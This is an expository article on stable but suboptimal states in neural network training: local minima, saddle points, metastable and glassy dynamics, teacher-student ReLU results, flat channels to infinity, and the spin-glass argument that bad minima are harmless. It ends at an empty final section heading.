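# Stable but suboptimal states in neural network training: local minima, metastability and glassy dynamics

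## Training, loss and what it means to be stuck

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Progress can stop before the network does what its designers wanted. Researchers commonly describe such a network as stuck in a local minimum, a term from mathematical optimisation, but this is often a guess. Several different conditions can halt progress or seem to halt it. Some end if training continues, others end only after a disturbance, and others never end under ordinary training.

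### Weights, loss and gradient descent

The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct answers, averaged over the training examples. With θ standing for all the weights together, it is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output for input xᵢ, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ scores the difference. Every setting of the weights has a loss, so one can picture the loss as a height over the space of all possible weights. This surface is the loss landscape. The mental picture has two horizontal dimensions, while real networks have thousands to billions.

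The gradient is the list of slopes of this surface, one for each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and moves the weights a short way downhill, replacing θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient and the learning rate η sets the length of the step. Computing the gradient over the full training set takes a lot of computation, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it from a small random batch of examples. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, so the weights jitter as they move. One pass through the training data is an epoch.

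The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, distinguishes a valley floor from a hilltop, which slopes alone cannot do. Its entries are the rates at which each slope changes as each weight changes. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, with the surface bending upwards where the eigenvalue is positive and downwards where it is negative.

A loss function with a single weight illustrates most of these ideas. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, uses the loss L(u) = (u² − 1)²/4, which has two valleys, at u = −1 and u = 1, and a hump of height 1/4 between them at u = 0. The gradient, u³ − u, is zero at all three points. The second derivative, 3u² − 1, equals 2 in the valleys and −1 on the hump. If a second weight v adds v²/2 to the loss, the hump becomes a saddle point, with one negative and one positive eigenvalue. If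 one valley were clearly lower than the other, the higher one would be a bad local minimum, because no small change from there would lower the loss.

Small downhill steps lead to −1 from any negative u and to 1 from any positive u. A resting state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training reaches it. Basins depend on the training method as well as the landscape. In Farid's example, both valley floors become unstable at η = 1, because each step overshoots the floor and lands farther away than it started. Near η = 1.6, the weight hops between the valleys even without random noise.

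### Three senses of "optimum"

Whether a state is suboptimal depends on the standard, and three are in use. The first is the lowest training loss. The second is the best performance on unseen data. *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* (2023) formalises this in the usual way, using the test loss, which is the expected loss over input-output pairs drawn from the process that generates the data. The third is the behaviour the designers intended, which seldom has a formula.

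Suppose engineers train a network to detect pneumonia in X-rays, and every positive example in the training set comes from one ward whose scanner prints a small mark in the corner. A network that responds only to the mark can bring the training loss to zero. It fails on X-rays from other hospitals, so it falls short of the best performance on unseen data. It also falls short of the intended behaviour, because it never learned to detect pneumonia. If the engineers had tested it on X-rays from the same ward, it would have scored perfectly and they would have missed the fault.

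Training loss and test loss differ systematically in some settings. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews double descent, in which test error first falls as a network grows, then peaks near the size at which training error first reaches zero, then falls again. Networks near that size fit the training data but perform poorly on other data. Terms such as local minimum and saddle point describe only the training loss, and a network at the global minimum of its training loss can still fall short of the other two standards.

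### What a flat loss curve leaves open

Engineers follow a training run by plotting the loss against the number of steps. In several important cases, experiments have shown that the curve went flat even though the weights had not come to rest at a point of zero gradient.

Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, trained a network of 819,557 weights on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. All runs reached zero training error by epoch 100, and the weights then kept moving long distances through a region of nearly constant loss. Some of that motion may come from the dropout Lipton used, which switches off random units at each step and so adds its own noise. Lipton also suggested that the weights might come to rest on data too hard for the network to fit exactly.

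Later measurements do not support that suggestion. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) measured the size of the gradient while training ResNet101, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. They cut the learning rate tenfold every 30 epochs. Between cuts, the loss stopped changing but the gradient stayed roughly the same size. To check whether longer training would change this, they ran one experiment for 300 epochs at a constant rate. The loss stopped improving after about 50 epochs, and the gradient still had not shrunk by the end. Transformer-XL, a language model, behaved the same way. They could bring the gradient to zero only on CIFAR-10, a set of small images.

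The loss can level off while the weights keep changing. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the function 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂. Gradient descent settles on a point at a learning rate of 0.01, but at 0.04 it cycles forever among a handful of points. The loss averaged over the cycle is constant, although the gradient never vanishes. On this account, the distribution of the weights over time converges in a large training run, even though the weights themselves keep changing.

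A large gradient can accompany progress or stagnation, so the gradient's size is a poor gauge of whether a run is stuck. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that in ImageNet and GPT-2 runs that were still improving, the gradient hardly shrank, and on ImageNet it grew.

Noise alone can stop the loss from falling. According to *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025), SGD with a fixed learning rate settles into a spread of positions around a stationary point and never reaches the minimum. Lowering the learning rate is therefore a sensible step before diagnosing a stall. If the loss then drops promptly, the run had probably reached a noise floor, and the stall can be explained without a trap in the loss landscape.

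### Look-alike states and how to tell them apart

Five kinds of state remain, and all of them can produce the same flat curve.

| State | What it is | Check that tells it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Local minimum | A setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss. | At zero gradient, all Hessian eigenvalues are positive; a slightly perturbed copy falls back. |
| Saddle point or other slow region | A place where the gradient is zero or tiny but a downhill direction exists. | A negative eigenvalue reveals a saddle; with longer training the loss falls again, with no climb first. |
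| Metastable state | A state that survives small disturbances and ends only when noise carries the weights over a barrier. | More noise shortens the stay, and less noise lengthens it. |
| Glassy state | Very slow, out-of-equilibrium relaxation that no single barrier explains. | Motion measured at different ages slows down as the run gets older. |
| Collapsed state | A state in which units have become inactive or identical and gradients do not restore them. | The affected units stay inactive or identical in longer training, but resume learning in a copy with a large enough push to those units. |

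The categories overlap. For instance, a metastable state can sit in an ordinary local minimum, in which case "local minimum" describes the shape of the landscape and "metastable" describes the effect of noise there. The checks also have limits.

The signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues classify a point only where the gradient is zero, and the gradient never reached zero in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet runs. The Hessian's size is another obstacle, since a network with a million weights has one with a trillion entries. Many eigenvalues are also so close to zero that their signs are of little use in classifying the point. Huang and Deng describe the typical spectrum as a few large values and a broad mass near zero.

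Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, found that standard methods of searching for points of zero gradient can stop where the gradient is not zero. These methods use the Hessian to predict where the gradient will vanish, and they stall where, according to the Hessian, the gradient does not change along its own direction, so the loss has a steady slope. For example, the function x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40 has zero gradient only at x = −3, y = 0, yet many searches end at x = √2, y = 0, where the slope is about 3.3. The search worked on a linear network, whose zero-gradient points are known exactly. After the team added a nonlinear function to the same network, the searches ended with gradients many orders of magnitude larger.

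**Perturbed copies.** Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, turned this check into a controlled experiment. They trained a network to a chosen time, copied it, added a small disturbance to one copy, and trained both on identical batches in identical order. They then measured the greatest excess loss along the straight line between the two results:

max over α of L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′), with α between 0 and 1.

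A value near zero means the copies are in the same basin. Changing a single weight reliably sent the copies to different basins early in training, but not later. Larger disturbances still separated networks that had withstood ordinary training noise, so stability has to be defined relative to the size of the disturbance. The straight line is also a strict test. Huang and Deng review evidence that a curved path of low loss often joins two solutions even when the loss rises along the straight line between them. For copies of equal loss, the measured value is therefore an upper limit on the true barrier, which is the smallest rise in loss needed to get from one copy to the other by any path.

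An engineer can strengthen SGD noise by raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch. Shrinking the batch is the cleaner test of the noise's effect, because a higher learning rate also lengthens every step. Long steps can make the weights overshoot and leave a valley even without noise, as in Farid's two-valley example.

**Motion at different ages.** Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, borrow this test from the physics of glasses. They let the network train for a waiting time t_w, record its M weights, and measure the mean squared distance that the weights cover in a further time t:

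Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = (1/M) Σ (wᵢ(t_w) − wᵢ(t_w + t))².

Once a system reaches a steady state, the result depends only on t. If the result also depends on t_w, and the system takes longer to cover the same distance when t_w is larger, the system is ageing.

Training for longer is the simplest way to check whether a state is permanent, but also the least conclusive. Suppose a state has a small, fixed probability of ending at each step. If its average duration were a third of the length of the run, about one run in twenty would still show no escape. A run of 100,000 steps with no escape is therefore evidence against average durations much below 33,000 steps, but it cannot distinguish a state that lasts ten million steps on average from a permanent one. Sudden changes can come late, as in grokking, where test accuracy jumps long after the training loss has levelled off.

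A finite run cannot prove that a state is permanent. Proof has to come from the structure of the network and its training rule. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) contains such an argument for collapsed states. The gradient for a weight is the product of the activity of the unit it comes from and the error signal passed back to the unit it leads to. If a unit's activity and error signal are both zero for every training example, all its incoming and outgoing weights have zero gradient, so gradient steps never revive it.

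### The analogy with physics

Much of this vocabulary comes from statistical physics, the theory of systems with very many interacting parts. The analogy treats the weights as the positions of particles and the loss as their energy. The training data correspond to fixed disorder, meaning random quantities that shape the energy surface and do not change while the particles move. SGD noise corresponds to heat. *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks* (Kerr Winter and Janssen, 2024) uses a loss that makes the parallel especially close. An example that the network classifies correctly by a sufficient margin adds nothing to the loss, just as two particles too far apart to touch add nothing to the energy. Any other example adds the square of the amount by which it falls short of that margin.

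The strength of the noise acts as an effective temperature, roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Huang and Deng derive this from a continuous-time approximation that holds for small learning rates,

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/S) C(θ)^½ dW,

in which S is the batch size, dW is a random kick of standard strength, and C(θ) describes how gradients vary from one example to the next. If C were the same everywhere and in every direction, the weights would eventually reach thermal equilibrium, where the probability of a state depends only on its loss and the temperature.

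*How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020) stresses that C depends on both position and direction in real training. C can also change sharply within a run. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies simplified networks that learn their target one component at a time, and the noise peaks just before the network learns each component. When the training answers contain no random errors, SGD ends exactly on the correct value of the leading component, whereas simulated Gaussian noise leaves the value scattered. Noise from a heat bath would likewise continue after the system reached the correct value. Kerr Winter and Janssen call SGD noise "highly unphysical" and replace it with uniform artificial noise whenever they measure motion. This makes their results easier to compare with glasses but less direct as evidence about ordinary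 training.

The assumption of equilibrium is the other weak point. At equilibrium, a system moves between any two states equally often in each direction. Huang and Deng explain that uneven SGD noise can break this balance and leave the weights circulating even after the loss has steadied. Engineers also usually change the learning rate, and therefore the temperature, during a run. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* avoids this complication by holding the learning rate and batch size fixed, and describes SGD as minimising U − TS, the average loss minus the temperature times the entropy, or spread, of the weights. This is a useful account of where such a run settles, but it does not justify every equilibrium formula. The classical law for the time needed to escape over a barrier, for example, assumes steady and even noise, so it needs correction before it applies to SGD.

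## Local minima in neural networks

Even a network with a single unit can have bad local minima. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth proved in 1996 that the number of local minima in the squared-error loss of a single logistic unit can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1.

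Even a unit with one weight, trained on two examples, can have a suboptimal local minimum. Suppose the unit outputs σ(wx), where σ is the logistic function, and the examples are x = 10 with target 0.5 and x = 1 with target 0.95. The error on the first example is smallest at w = 0, and the error on the second is smallest at w = 2.94. The summed squared error has a minimum of about 0.20 near w = 0.02 and another of 0.25 near w = 2.94, and it rises to about 0.36 between them. The higher minimum exists because the logistic function levels off. Once w is well above zero, σ(10w) is almost exactly 1, so the example at x = 10 adds an almost constant error and contributes almost no gradient.

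If the unit has 20 inputs, each with its own pair of such examples in which all the other inputs are zero, the loss is a sum of 20 separate one-weight losses. Each weight can settle in either valley, so the loss has 2²⁰ local minima, about a million, and only one is global. If each random starting weight had a 50% chance of settling in the better valley, about one run in a million would find the global minimum.

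This example depends on hand-picked data that no setting of the weights can fit, so it does not show whether bad minima also occur when the data are ordinary and some setting of the weights fits them perfectly.

### Students and teachers

Teacher-student problems are designed to answer that. A fixed network, the teacher, supplies the correct answers, and a second network of the same form, the student, learns to reproduce them. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied students that compute

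f(x) = Σ max(0, wᵢ·x),

where wᵢ is the weight vector of unit i. The function max(0, z), known as ReLU, passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The teacher has k such units, whose weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The inputs follow a normal distribution, and the loss is half the squared difference between the two outputs, averaged over the whole distribution. Training loss and test loss are therefore the same number. Since the intended behaviour is to copy the teacher, a bad minimum here falls short in all three senses of "optimum".

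A student with k units can reach zero loss by copying the teacher's vectors in any order. Safran and Shamir nevertheless proved that bad minima exist for every k from 6 to 20. They first ran gradient descent until the gradient was almost zero, at a point where the loss was clearly positive. A tiny gradient does not prove that a minimum is nearby, so they used a lower bound on the loss F at distance t from that point, in any direction u:

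F(w + tu) ≥ F(w) − εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

Here ε is the size of the gradient, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and B bounds the third-order term. If ε is small enough and λ is positive, the middle term outweighs the other two at some small distance. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of that radius than at its centre, so a local minimum must lie inside. A computer checked these quantities with guaranteed precision, and every minimum lay within two millionths of the point where gradient descent had stopped.

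The result also holds for any larger number of inputs. With many inputs, it extends to nearly all teachers with random weights, because random vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular.

Safran and Shamir measured how often training reaches these minima by running gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of sizes. Huang (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 runs per combination in a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. Huang's simulations tracked the overlaps between weight vectors, which fully determine the loss in this problem. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a bad minimum.

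| Teacher units | Equal student, Safran and Shamir | Equal student, Huang | One extra unit, Safran and Shamir | One extra unit, Huang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.91% | none found | – |
| 8 | 12.6% | 13.16% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 33.27% | 0.1% | 1.93% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 54.62% | 0.3% | 5.74% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 71.69% | 5.5% | 13.50% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 82.48% | 18% | 28.58% |
| 18 | 90% | 90.42% | 36.9% | 42.25% |
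| 20 | 94% | 94.76% | – | – |

The two sets of results agree closely when the student and teacher are the same size but less well when the student has an extra unit, possibly because Huang applied a looser test. Huang counted a run as a local minimum if the overlaps had almost stopped changing, without checking the curvature, so some of those runs may have been passing slowly by a saddle point. Safran and Shamir counted only minima they had certified.

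The minima are common at larger sizes, but their loss is low. When the student and teacher were the same size, the average loss at these minima was between 0.020 and 0.033. A student that gave the teacher's average output for every input would have a loss of about 0.17k for k units, which is 1.0 for 6 units and 3.4 for 20. The students in bad minima had therefore learned nearly all of the teacher's behaviour.

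### Inside a bad minimum

The smallest bad minimum that Safran and Shamir found has six units, and three of their 1,000 runs ended there. Choose the coordinates so that each teacher unit responds to one input, with a weight of 1. The student's weights are then as follows:

- Unit 1 has a weight of −0.60 on input 1 and 0.22 on each of the other five inputs.
- Units 2 to 6 each have a weight of 0.99 on their own input, 0.31 on input 1 and −0.05 on each of the remaining four.

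Units 2 to 6 nearly match their teacher units. Unit 1 points away from the remaining teacher unit, and the other five compensate by tilting towards input 1.

Suppose input 1 is 1 and the others are 0. The teacher outputs 1, but the student outputs 1.54, with nothing from unit 1 and 0.31 from each of the other five units. If input 1 is −1 instead, the teacher outputs 0 and the student outputs 0.60, all of it from unit 1.

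The loss would fall to zero if unit 1 reversed direction and the other five units stopped leaning toward positive values of input 1. However, reversing unit 1 first adds to an output that is already too high when input 1 is positive, and straightening the other five first leaves no unit that responds to positive values of input 1. Moving all six together in a straight line also raises the loss before lowering it. Safran and Shamir's formula gives a loss of 0.025 at the bad minimum, about 0.084 halfway to the perfect student, and 0 at the end. The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the bad minimum is positive (0.0047), so every sufficiently small change raises the loss, although in some directions only slightly.

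In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) found the same pattern in larger networks. They sorted the bad minima into families by how many student units point away from the teacher's, and each family has its own loss. In the thesis, runs with 17 student and 17 teacher units clustered near losses of 0.0125, 0.0240 and 0.0354 for one, two and three reversed units. With each additional reversed unit, the other units have to compensate more, and beyond some number the arrangement becomes unstable.

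Bad minima can also form without reversed units. When Huang replaced ReLU with a smooth S-shaped function, a few trial runs still ended in what appeared to be bad minima, but none of these had reversed units.

### What one or two extra units change

Adding a student unit turns the simplest local minimum, which has one reversed unit, into a saddle point. If the new unit's weights are all zero, the loss stays the same, but the unit can begin to copy the unmatched teacher unit while the others gradually stop compensating. Huang and colleagues checked this by slightly disturbing the weights and running gradient descent for another 1,000 steps. Students the same size as the teacher returned to the minimum, while students with extra units moved away.

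The same paper counts where 10,000 runs ended for a teacher with 17 units:

| Reversed units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

When the student network has one more unit than the teacher, the family of minima with a single reversed unit disappears, while the families with several remain. The remaining minima differ from the old ones by more than an added idle unit. In the smallest such minimum that Safran and Shamir found, with nine student units and eight teacher units, two student units point away from the same teacher unit. Adding an idle unit to the minimum with one reversed unit would not produce that arrangement.

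Two extra units remove nearly all the remaining failures, but the exact rate is uncertain. In a separate comparison of training methods, Huang and colleagues report that only 77.50% of runs with 19 student units reached the global minimum, compared with 99.63% in the table above. In the same comparison, a version that trains the output weights succeeded in 99.48% of runs. Safran and Shamir found no bad minima with two or more extra units in 1,000 runs at each size up to 20 student units.

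The thesis shows the same effect during training with a 20-unit teacher. Students with 20 units often stay on one of several discrete loss plateaus, while students with 21 or 22 units escape to the global minimum more often. These plateaus are the loss levels of the families of bad minima, unlike the early plateau, where all the student units still resemble one another.

Huang also searched for low-loss paths between copies of the same bad minimum that differed only in the order of their units. At equal sizes, the paths crossed clear barriers. With one extra unit, several paths entered the valley of the global minimum instead. The search was sensitive to numerical settings, and Huang treats it as exploratory.

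Extra units help only if training can switch them off once they are no longer needed. In another experiment, Huang fixed the length of every student weight vector. With 19 student units and 17 teacher units, even the best runs ended at a loss of about 0.355, because the two surplus units could not shrink to zero.

### Theorems that rule out bad minima

Other theorems rule out bad local minima under different assumptions. Kawaguchi proved in 2016 that deep linear networks have none when the loss is the squared error and the data meet mild conditions. Each layer of a linear network computes weighted sums of its inputs, with no nonlinear function such as ReLU between layers.

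The smallest example has two weights and the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The loss and its gradient are both zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1. The only other point with zero gradient is the origin, w₁ = w₂ = 0, where the loss is ½. The origin is a saddle because the loss falls if both weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. With three weights and the loss ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², the origin is still not a minimum, but all second derivatives there are zero, so a direction that lowers the loss is harder to find.

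Kawaguchi's theorem depends on the network being linear. Safran and Shamir's six-unit network has only one hidden layer, yet with ReLU it has a bad local minimum. The theorem also concerns only the lowest loss a linear function can achieve. If the task needs a nonlinear function, a linear network will perform poorly on unseen data even at its global minimum.

Results for very wide networks allow nonlinear units, and many rest on a short argument. Suppose there are N training examples and at least N units in the last hidden layer. Let H be the matrix of these units' outputs, with one row per example, and let r be the vector of the network's errors. For squared error, the gradient with respect to the output weights is proportional to Hᵀr. If the rows of H are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others, this gradient can vanish only when every error is zero. Any point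 of zero gradient with independent rows is therefore a global minimum of the training loss.

This does not contradict the teacher-student results, because Safran and Shamir average the loss over an infinite set of possible inputs, and no finite network has a unit for each of them. The argument also concerns only the training loss.

Other theorems guarantee that training succeeds in the limit of infinite width, but Huang and colleagues point out that these theorems give little guidance on how wide a real network has to be. Choromanska and colleagues use the physics of spin glasses to argue that nearly all minima of large networks are about equally good.

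### A counterexample at any width

The argument for wide networks fails if the rows of H are not independent, however many units there are. Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, used this exception to construct bad minima. For a network of logistic units with one input, they gave every hidden unit the same input weight and bias (a constant added to the unit's input). All the columns of H are then proportional, and the hidden layer can compute no more than a single unit could.

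The network could escape this point only if its units became different from one another, but Ding, Li and Sun chose the target outputs so that small differences do not reduce the loss. A small change to a unit's input weight has no first-order effect on the loss, and the second-order effect, which depends on the curvature of the logistic function, makes the errors larger. The point is therefore a local minimum with a positive loss. But a network of this kind with at least N units can fit any N targets exactly if the inputs are all different, so the global minimum of the loss is zero.

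The construction works for almost any set of inputs, but its targets are specially chosen. It disproves the claim that width alone removes every bad minimum, but doesn't show that wide networks often end up in one. Random starting weights make the hidden units different, and training would have to make them all converge to reach this point.

### Channels to infinity

Some training runs end at what looks like a flat local minimum, although the loss is still falling. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) traces such endpoints to long, narrow valleys in which certain weights grow without limit.

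The channels run parallel to lines of stationary points that duplicated units create. In a network at a point of zero gradient, a unit with output weight a can be replaced by two copies with the same input weights as the original and output weights of γa and (1 − γ)a. Their contributions add up to the original's for any value of γ, so varying γ traces an infinite line along which the loss is constant and the gradient is zero. Most points on these lines are saddles. In small networks without biases, some lines contain a stretch of local minima, and between 10% and 30% of training runs ended on such a stretch. Adding biases removed nearly all of these stretches.

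In a channel, the input weights of two units approach each other while their output weights grow in opposite directions. Let w be the average of the two input weight vectors, 2ε the distance between them and Δ the direction from one to the other. The pair's contribution to the output is

(c/2 + b/2ε) σ((w + εΔ)·x) + (c/2 − b/2ε) σ((w − εΔ)·x),

where σ is now any smooth activation function, and b and c settle to constants. With b = 1 and c = 0, the output weights are 5 and −5 at ε = 0.1, and 50 and −50 at ε = 0.01. The large weights magnify the small difference between the units. As ε shrinks to zero, the magnified difference becomes a derivative, and the pair computes

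cσ(w·x) + b(Δ·x)σ′(w·x).

The term with σ′ is a gated linear unit, a linear function of the input multiplied by a factor that can amplify or reduce it. Two ordinary units cannot compute this function exactly with finite weights, so training improves the approximation by making the output weights larger.

The improvement soon becomes tiny. Near the end of a channel, the loss is approximately L₀ + hε², where L₀ is the limit and h is a positive constant. Each time ε halves, the output weights roughly double, the remaining possible reduction in loss falls to a quarter, and the slope along the channel falls to an eighth. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the output weights therefore grow as the fourth root of the training time, so doubling them multiplies the total training time by about sixteen.

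In practice, ordinary training stops much earlier. The channel's walls become steeper as its floor becomes flatter, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grows in proportion to 1/ε². Gradient descent becomes unstable when this eigenvalue exceeds 2/η, which is also why the valleys in Farid's example become unstable at η = 1. The smallest ε that training can reach is therefore proportional to √η, so halving it requires a learning rate four times smaller. In an example with four weights, SGD and its widely used variant Adam both found the entrance to a channel easily but then stalled near it. A penalty on large weights also limits progress along the channel, because it eventually outweighs the gain from going further.

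Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 small networks, with up to 16 inputs and up to three hidden layers, from random starting weights. On every type of task they tried, a substantial share of runs ended in channels, and the share was larger for rougher target functions. They expect large models to have channels too, but have not yet measured how common they are there.

These endpoints are hard to distinguish from minima using the usual checks. The loss curve is flat, the Hessian shows that the loss is steep in some directions and almost flat in others, and more training seems to change nothing. The weights are a better indication. Martinelli and colleagues looked for networks with very large weights and a pair of units whose input weights pointed in almost the same direction, then confirmed that more than 90% of each update moved the weights along the channel.

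A network that stops in a channel may still have learned well. The training losses in channels were similar to those in ordinary minima. In the four-weight example, the lowest possible loss lies at the infinite end of a channel, so no finite weights are optimal. A network that stalls there falls short of the lowest training loss, but it already closely approximates the best function available.

### Minima that exist and minima that training reaches

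Some bad minima certainly exist, yet training never seems to find them. Arjevani (2023), in *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, examines families of these in the teacher-student problem. Earlier work had proved that they are local minima for essentially any number of inputs d, but standard gradient methods with the usual random starting weights do not end there. In one hidden family, the loss is approximately

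½ − 1/π − 4/(3π√d),

or about 0.14 for 100 inputs. A family of bad minima that training does reach has a loss of about 0.003 at the same size.

The two kinds of minimum are hard to tell apart by their curvature, because their Hessian eigenvalues differ only by terms that shrink as d grows. Arjevani calculated those terms and showed that they determine the shape of the path along which the loss rises most slowly from each minimum. The paths from hidden minima have a different symmetry, which gives a way to recognise these minima but does not yet explain why training avoids them.

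A small change in the network can also greatly change how often training reaches a bad minimum. In Huang and colleagues' count for the 17-unit teacher, at least 83% of runs ended in bad minima when the student had 17 units. With 19 units, bad minima still existed, but only 0.36% of runs ended in them. These figures depend on the starting weights and the training method as well as the landscape, so theorems about whether bad minima exist cannot provide them.

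Most of the runs behind these figures used gradient descent without noise. Huang and colleagues show that SGD follows the same path if it sees fresh examples at every step, the number of inputs is very large and the learning rate is small enough. SGD then ends in the same bad minima. At higher learning rates, the noise no longer averages out. Huang and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that SGD may then escape from the narrow valleys that remain when the student has an extra unit.

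## The spin-glass argument that bad minima are harmless

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) argued in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* that local minima matter little in large networks, because nearly all the minima that training reaches are about as good as the best one. They made a series of assumptions that turn a network's loss into the energy of a spin glass, a physical system whose landscape mathematicians had already studied in detail.

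### Spin glasses and the p-spin model

A spin glass is a magnetic alloy with conflicting forces between its atoms. Each atom has a spin, which points up or down in the simplest models. In an ordinary magnet, every pair of neighbouring spins has less energy when the two are aligned, so the lowest-energy state is all up or all down. In a spin glass, a random subset of pairs has less energy when opposed instead. Suppose the energy is lower when A aligns with B, when B aligns with C, and when A and C are opposed. No arrangement of the three meets all these conditions. Physicists call this frustration, and it leaves a large system with many different compromises.

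The spherical p-spin model uses real numbers instead of up and down, and its spins interact in groups of p. For p = 3, the energy is

E(w) = (1/N) Σ xᵢⱼₖ wᵢ wⱼ wₖ,

where N is the number of spins, wᵢ is the value of spin i, and the sum runs over all i, j and k from 1 to N. Each xᵢⱼₖ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and stays fixed while the spins change. The squares of the spins must add up to N, which confines w to a sphere. Without that constraint, the energy could fall forever as the spins grew.

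The model with p = 2 has only two minima, which are equally deep. Sagun, Güney and colleagues (2014) explain in *Explorations on high dimensional landscapes* that three is the smallest p for which the number of zero-gradient points grows exponentially with N.

### Saddles above, minima below

In a large p-spin model, zero-gradient points are mostly saddles above the threshold energy, −2√((p − 1)/p) N, and mostly minima below it. For p = 3, the threshold is −1.633N, and Sagun and colleagues put the lowest energy at −1.657N. A random starting point has an energy close to zero compared with these values, so a search that stops at the threshold has achieved 98.5% of the possible decrease in energy.

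Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics*, derive the changeover from the Hessian. At a zero-gradient point with energy eN, the Hessian is a random matrix plus a constant that raises all its eigenvalues equally. For p = 3, the random part has eigenvalues between about −4.9 and 4.9, and the constant is −3e. Lower points therefore curve upwards more strongly:

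- At e = −1, the eigenvalues run from −1.9 to 7.9, and about 14% of directions lead downhill.
- At e = −1.633, they run from 0 to 9.8, so the downhill directions have just disappeared.
- At e = −1.65, they run from 0.05 to 9.85, and the point is a minimum.

A few eigenvalues can fall outside this range, so some saddles also exist below the threshold. The lowest layer of this band contains only minima, the next also contains saddles with one downhill direction, and so on. Minima still outnumber saddles throughout the band. The formulas that Choromanska and colleagues use give roughly e^(0.013N) minima for p = 3, or about half a million when N is 1,000. The total number of zero-gradient points is about 2^(N/2), or 10¹⁵⁰ for the same N, and nearly all of them are saddles above the threshold.

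If a network's loss had this shape, training would get past the saddles and end in one of many minima of similar quality. The argument therefore depends on whether the loss resembles the p-spin energy.

### Turning a network into a spin glass

Choromanska and colleagues start from the fact that the output of a ReLU network without biases is exactly a sum over all paths from an input to the output. A path is active if every unit on it has a nonzero output. Each active path contributes its input value multiplied by the weights along it, and the other paths contribute nothing. With two hidden layers, every path has three weights, so the output is a sum of triple products of weights, like the p-spin energy with p = 3.

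A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and one output has 7,550 weights and 100 × 50 × 50 = 250,000 paths. The table compares it with its spin-glass counterpart.

| Assumption | Spin-glass counterpart | Actual network |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | Each of the 250,000 paths has its own random input. | The network has 100 inputs, and the 2,500 paths from each one share its value. |
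| Independent activity | Every path is active with the same probability, whatever the input. | The input determines which units are active, and an inactive unit blocks every path through it. |
| Redundancy | 63 distinct weights replace all 7,550. | Every weight can take its own value. |
| Uniformity | Every ordered triple of distinct weights occurs equally often, even one weight three times. | Each path takes one weight from each layer. |
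| Spherical constraint | The sum of the squared weights is fixed. | Ordinary training changes this sum. |

The number 63 is the cube root of the number of paths, so each triple has exactly one path. Choromanska and colleagues support the redundancy assumption with evidence that up to 95% of a large network's weights can be redundant. Removing that many would still leave about 380 weights here, six times the model's 63.

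A ReLU network is nonlinear because the input determines which paths are active. The assumption about activity removes this dependence, so averaging over activity multiplies every path by the same constant. The averaged output is then linear in the inputs, though still a complicated function of the weights.

The spin-glass argument also leaves out the training task. For the two loss functions that Choromanska and colleagues consider, the correct answers either become part of a constant or cancel out by symmetry. The remaining formula describes the loss on a single random example and does not include the number of training examples, so it cannot distinguish an overparameterised network from an underparameterised one. In the teacher-student experiments of the previous section, that distinction mattered more than network size alone.

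### Concessions and later work

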